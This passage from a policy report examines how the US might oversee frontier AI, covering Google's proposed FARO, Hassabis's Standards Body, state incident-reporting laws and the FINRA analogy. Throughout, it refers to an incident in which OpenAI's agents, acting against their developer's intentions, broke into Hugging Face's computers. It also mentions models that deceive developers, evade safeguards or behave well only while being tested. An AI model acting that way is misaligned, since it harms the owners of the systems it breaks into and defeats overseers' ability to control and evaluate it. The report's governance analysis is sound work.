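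Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If the alert of 27 June had counted as one, the report would have been due by 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, which would have made the report due by 30 June, more than a week before OpenAI launched the agents that carried out the attack.

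It isn't clear that either law would have required OpenAI to report the alert, since its own staff didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall below that threshold, so for early warning, the definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline.

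California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically for frontier AI. California can seek up to $1 million per violation of its law, SB 53, much more than under the consumer law it used to sue OpenAI. But neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to get permission before a dangerous test, and a state office that receives a worrying report can't simply order the developer to stop.

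| Measure | Kind | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Frontier-specific | To test, if the developer agrees |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Cross-sector | To stop foreign nationals' access |
| FTC inquiry | Cross-sector | To be told, on demand |
| California's lawsuit | Cross-sector | To punish, and to stop through a court |
| California's and New York's frontier laws | Frontier-specific | To be told, and to punish violations |

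None of these measures is sectoral, which strongly supports the argument's first premise. In 2026, governments could have used any of their sector regulators but turned to other bodies. New York comes closest to an exception because it put its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, but the office oversees frontier developers, not only banks.

### Could the hub have powers?

Google's design could fill some of these gaps if Congress gave the hub legal authority, as the Center for AI Policy wanted. The passage on thresholds in Google's white paper allows for this, and even the British government came to expect binding rules for the most capable models.

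A hub with all four powers would in effect be a frontier regulator, and Google opposed something close to that in 2023. But Congress could grant the powers separately. A duty to report serious incidents in training, testing and internal use would have given the government a chance to hear about the alert in June, and it would burden developers much less than a licensing requirement. Bills in Congress go further. For example, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would provide for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express.

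A power to stop tests would be harder to design. The July attack began on a weekend and lasted about two days, so an agency that needed a week to hold a hearing would have acted too late. The agency would need authority to order an immediate pause, and staff who could tell a dangerous test from an ordinary one that looks alarming. Dangerous-capability tests are supposed to produce alarming results, and if the agency stopped every test that did, it would learn less about the models.

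A hub with powers could also lose the cooperation that NIST gets as an adviser. American aviation deals with this by having one agency collect reports and another impose penalties. Pilots can report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI could let developers report a near miss like the one in June to a hub such as CAISI, while another agency kept the power to act when AI agents break into other people's computers.

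## What does Google now propose for frontier models, and what would it cover?

In June 2026, three years after it argued against a new AI agency, Google proposed a separate regulator for the most capable ("frontier") models. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a private Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which AI companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Existing laws, with some amendments, would continue to cover widely deployed AI, including everyday products such as chatbots and image generators.

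### How FARO would work

A company would become a member of FARO by developing a frontier model. At first, that could mean any model whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, roughly the threshold in California's law. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

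6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup>

Like Microsoft in 2023, Google treats computing power as a placeholder and wants NIST or FARO to replace it promptly with a capability standard. That standard would depend on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Each member would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company would set levels of risk and the safeguards for each, explain how it protects unreleased models from theft, lay out plans for responding to critical incidents, and say who inside the company is responsible. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

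An independent audit firm would check the company once a year. The first audits would cover only procedure. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each model can help with nerve agents, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 20% of the questions usefully. A procedural auditor would check that the company ran the test and added the safeguards when required. "Substantive" audits, which Google wants once FARO has adopted technical standards, would assess whether the questions were good and whether 20% was a sensible limit.

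Google would give the audited companies three protections. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, to reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets. A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report. The final report would go to FARO in confidence. Customers and journalists might therefore never learn which companies had failed, though secrecy makes sense when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw. The limit on documents is a bigger problem. METR needed more than a thousand transcripts to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in July, and an auditor with only model cards would have learned far less.

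FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, though Google doesn't specify how many of each. The supervising agency could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI experts, and its staff could have security clearances. Developers would still give national security agencies early access to some models.

Google's proposal is much less clear about what FARO could do to a company that ignored it. Google's examples are bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", subject to a government veto. But in the post that launched the paper, Walker (2026) described the audits as "independent, voluntary". In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) interpret the attestation as a form of certification rather than a government power to block a release. Google doesn't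 explain what would happen if a company refused to attest or attested falsely. FARO would receive information and might later have models tested, but any power to stop or punish a developer would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

### What changed after 2023

The table compares the proposal with Google's documents of 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 and 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday uses of AI | Sector regulators apply existing law | The federal government applies existing law and amends some of it |
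| Frontier models | "Additional oversight" by no named body | FARO, under a federal agency |
| Threshold | Size or capability, not specified | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then cyber and CBRN capabilities |
| Duty before release | None clearly stated | Attestation to FARO |
| Outside checks | Internal or external experts assess high-risk systems | Independent audit firms check frontier developers every year |
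| NIST | Advises sector regulators as the hub | May write the capability standard |
| Watermarks on AI-generated material | Companies agree on common practices | Federal law requires them |
| Method | Focus on outputs | Focus on outputs |

Google still prefers existing law and still wants governments to regulate what AI produces rather than how engineers build it. It also kept the threshold idea from its 2023 white paper, and now has an organisation to apply it.

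The proposal no longer uses the phrase "hub-and-spoke" or calls for every agency to be an AI agency. Its part on widely deployed AI has sections on jobs, children, energy, information integrity, copyright and privacy, but none on medicine, banking or transport. Google still relies on existing laws, many of which sector regulators enforce, but the proposal no longer gives anyone the job of advising those regulators. NIST might write a single standard for frontier models, and FARO would have no duty to share its expertise with a bank supervisor or the FDA.

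OpenAI's current position is in some ways closer to Google's old one. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's central testing body, though it hasn't addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

In *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (2026), Walker explained the proposal to Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. Walker said it was "time to break the stalemate" between heavy regulation and none, because the tools are becoming more powerful and people need reasons to trust them. He argued that industry should help write the standards because models advance every few months, while a law can stay fixed for years. He also said a privately funded body could pay computer scientists what they earn elsewhere.

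Walker didn't mention the 2023 design, so he didn't explain why NIST was no longer suitable as the hub. His points about speed and pay would be fair criticisms of that design, especially given CAISI's small budget. But they don't explain why the sector regulators should lose their adviser, since a bank supervisor needs technical help whether or not FARO exists.

### Misalignment and models inside the company

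Google's paper doesn't mention misalignment. The capability standard concerns what a model could help someone do, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting against their developer's intentions. Frazier raised that attack with Walker and asked whether it called for a more drastic measure, such as a kill switch. Walker replied that FARO would complement government testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but he did not propose any test for loss of control.

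The standard is a better way to choose FARO's members than this suggests. A misaligned model is most dangerous if it can also break into computers, so a test of cyber capabilities would identify many of the models worth worrying about. But once a company has joined, Google's plan doesn't specifically require anyone to look for misalignment.

Google also says little about models that a company uses only internally. A company would become a member when it develops a frontier model, so FARO could cover developers that haven't released anything. Google wants standards for "building, testing, and deploying" advanced systems, which could extend to internal tests. It also mentions incident reporting, but doesn't define an incident or say whether one inside the company would count. The specific duties are mostly about release or theft, such as attesting before a launch and protecting unreleased models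 from theft. A company wouldn't have to tell FARO before using a model internally, even to run thousands of agents on a dangerous task.

The safety framework could partly fill these gaps, because an auditor would check whether the company followed it. Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework goes well beyond what Google would require of FARO's members. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model might cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, addressed the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, correct or shut it down, though it treats this work as exploratory. It also extended the company's safety reviews to some large internal deployments, where a model very good at AI research could pose a risk before release. Google's June paper links to a later version, 3.1.

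If FARO existed, an auditor could hold Google to those promises. But the audit would be procedural, comparing each company only with its own framework. A competitor whose framework left out misalignment and internal use could therefore pass, while a company that promised more would have more ways to fail.

Google's proposal would require less on internal use than California's law, which already makes large developers address catastrophic risks from their own use of models. Both could apply at once, but oversight of internal use could weaken if a federal law created FARO and overrode state laws. Google thinks the federal government should lead on national security, but Pielemeier and colleagues found no explicit position on whether federal law should displace state law.

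### Hassabis's plan

Three weeks after Google's paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called it a personal manifesto, so it isn't necessarily Google's official position. Hassabis also wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight, but his version, which he calls a Standards Body, would do much more testing than Google's.

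Developers would give the Standards Body their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for cyber, biological and other severe risks. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The Standards Body would update the tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write some of them in secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass.

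Hassabis also suggests checking whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards, and whether people can read a model's reasoning. His plan therefore comes closer to addressing misalignment than Google's paper does. But a system that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, and a review shortly before release can't prevent harm during earlier experiments inside the company. Hassabis would encourage developers to maintain strong internal security and vet important staff, but he doesn't propose any review of models for internal use.

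| | Google's FARO proposal | Google DeepMind's framework | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Part of the capability standard | Critical capability levels | Tests before release |
| Misalignment | Not mentioned | Exploratory approach | Tests for deception and for evading safeguards |
| Use inside the company | Protection against theft; unclear otherwise | Reviews of some large deployments | Internal security encouraged |
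| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models | Google | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily |

Unlike Google's paper, his plan would let the Standards Body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This might help if each company wanted to slow down but feared that its competitors wouldn't.

Hassabis had prepared the plan for months and discussed it with nearly every large AI developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He decided to publish after seeing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". He also thought the government's case-by-case talks with developers couldn't go on for long. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya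 Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed the plan. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also praised it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The difference matters most while review under Hassabis's plan is voluntary, because a developer could refuse it and release a dangerous model anyway. Nobody knows how long it would take to make the tests reliable enough to be compulsory.

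Hassabis wants to include frontier models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. A ban on selling untested models in the United States would give that body some leverage over companies that want American customers, but little over companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

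### The brokers' regulator

Google and Hassabis both point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, linked in Google's paper, FINRA is a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation, an arrangement that financial regulators have refined for almost a century.

FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and writes rules, which generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If a broker keeps trading a retired customer's shares only to earn commissions, FINRA can fine the broker or ban him from the industry. He can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

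This is a much stronger arrangement than voluntary audits. Google's other examples are less consistent. The American Medical Association is a voluntary association that can't take away a doctor's licence, a power held by state medical boards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation had only voluntary standards until Congress made such standards mandatory, after a blackout in 2003 left about 50 million people without power. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron and other accounting scandals discredited the auditors' own system of peer review. The SEC appoints its members, and only two of the five may be accountants. The electricity and audit cases support the idea of a specialised body outside the civil service, but they also suggest that it needs legal powers.

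FARO would be at a disadvantage because it would have very few members. FINRA has roughly 3,000 firms, so each provides about 0.03% of members' payments on average. If six AI developers shared FARO's costs equally, each would provide about 17%. Losing a member would seriously damage FARO's budget, and its staff would know that when they considered a penalty. A law that made the fees compulsory would considerably reduce this problem.

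FINRA also works with more settled rules. An examiner can compare a broker's records with the customer's instructions, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether a model is deceptive. Even in finance, both private and public examiners can miss serious wrongdoing, as FINRA and the SEC did when they examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his enormous fraud.

The proposal also raises a constitutional problem, which Frazier mentioned when introducing the interview but didn't put to Walker. Courts limit how far the government can delegate its powers to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. The same reasoning could make it hard for FARO to ban a model or expel a developer immediately. A government agency would have to be ready to confirm urgent orders quickly,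 since the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days.

### Money, access and secrets

Soon after Hassabis published his plan, policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined it for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One of them had been the NSA's chief AI officer and another NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they identify five unresolved issues: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

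They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than industry, though critics worry that those representatives may come to serve other interests. Google promises independent directors but doesn't promise that they will hold a majority. When Frazier raised the risk that large companies would use FARO to keep out competitors, Walker agreed that its designers should learn from how existing bodies handle boards and incentives, but he didn't commit to any particular rule.

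Nguyen and colleagues would instead let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would help conduct the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than a few independent directors could. But somebody else would have to pay for setting the standards, which could be hard given how little money CAISI gets.

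Access is at least as important. Companies now decide, for each release, what outside evaluators may see, and make them sign confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include "internal, non-deployed systems". Of the changes they suggest to these plans, including these systems would do the most about misalignment, because an evaluator could examine an agent while its developer was still testing it. Google's list of approved documents would have to be much longer.

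An organisation that holds every developer's unreleased models would also be an attractive target for spies. To guard against this, Google would give the staff security clearances, keep audit reports confidential and leave classified testing to the government. Nguyen and colleagues also propose deciding in advance which results to publish, which to show only to the developer and which to classify. Without such rules, they expect officials to classify more and more. That worry is reasonable, given CAISI's trouble publishing its results.

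Google hopes other governments will accept FARO's verification of a model and verify American developers' models automatically. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would trust a body funded by American companies. They would reserve seats on it for allied governments and public-interest groups, and have it assess weapons risks as well as effects on matters such as privacy. Walker thought the United States and international standards bodies could work in parallel, starting with an agreement among the leading developers.

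The two sides agree most about measurement. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and a company can change a model after it has been certified. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying particular models. This is a good argument for Google starting with procedural audits, but a weaker one for doing them only once a year, because frontier developers release several models in that time.

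### Is supervised self-regulation enough?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, accepts that companies can help write the rules. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin in 2024, he wanted the government to act less as "a dictator of practices" and more as an overseer of safety standards. That is close to Google's description of FARO. But in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler also wants to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed similar terms for an offer that AI executives made to world leaders in June. It called for adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable.

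Google could reply that a federal agency would supervise FARO and could overrule it. If Congress gave that agency real powers, this would address much of the criticism. But if the audits stayed voluntary, a company could withdraw when it expected a bad result, leaving the agency with nothing to supervise.

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, is more hostile to self-regulation. In *Slippery slop*, she compares it with Meta's attempts to govern itself from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to keep the government away. Like Google, she emphasises that existing law already applies to AI, but she would use it against developers, through product liability, consumer protection and, where the law allows, criminal charges against executives. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her criticism applies fully to a voluntary FARO and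 less to one with compulsory membership and an active federal supervisor.

The nuclear industry offers some evidence for Google's side. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making plants safer and more profitable. The institute worked partly because the companies supplied their best experts. AI developers would be more reluctant to lend important staff to inspect a rival.

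The piece also argues that companies regulate themselves well when they fear something worse from the government, and that Washington probably can no longer make such a threat credible. Nuclear operators had a public regulator that could shut down a reactor, and without an equivalent, FARO would copy only half of the nuclear system.

### The response in Washington

The Trump administration took up the idea quickly. By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan didn't settle who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do. The SEC would be a slightly odd choice, since it mainly protects investors and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still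 private companies.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump had refused in May to sign a separate draft on voluntary access to models. He worried that even that draft "could have been a blocker", according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). A regulator that could eventually keep models off the market would presumably face stronger resistance.

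On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The external auditor resembles part of Google's plan, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also doesn't create a FARO to set common standards or receive the auditors' reports. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to decide how much oversight they get.

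An executive order could help set up a voluntary organisation, but Congress would almost certainly have to act before membership, fees and tests became compulsory for every frontier developer. As of November 2026, it had not passed such a law. The bill to establish CAISI and the AI Kill Switch Act were both pending. If they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

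The companies won't be asking the new Congress for the same thing. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block releases, while Meta rejects reviews before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead if it is delayed by even a month. Google's proposal falls between the two, so it may appeal as a compromise. But a compromise with Meta would probably remove the compulsory testing that Hassabis wants, and one with Anthropic would let the government block models, a power Google hasn't asked for it to have.
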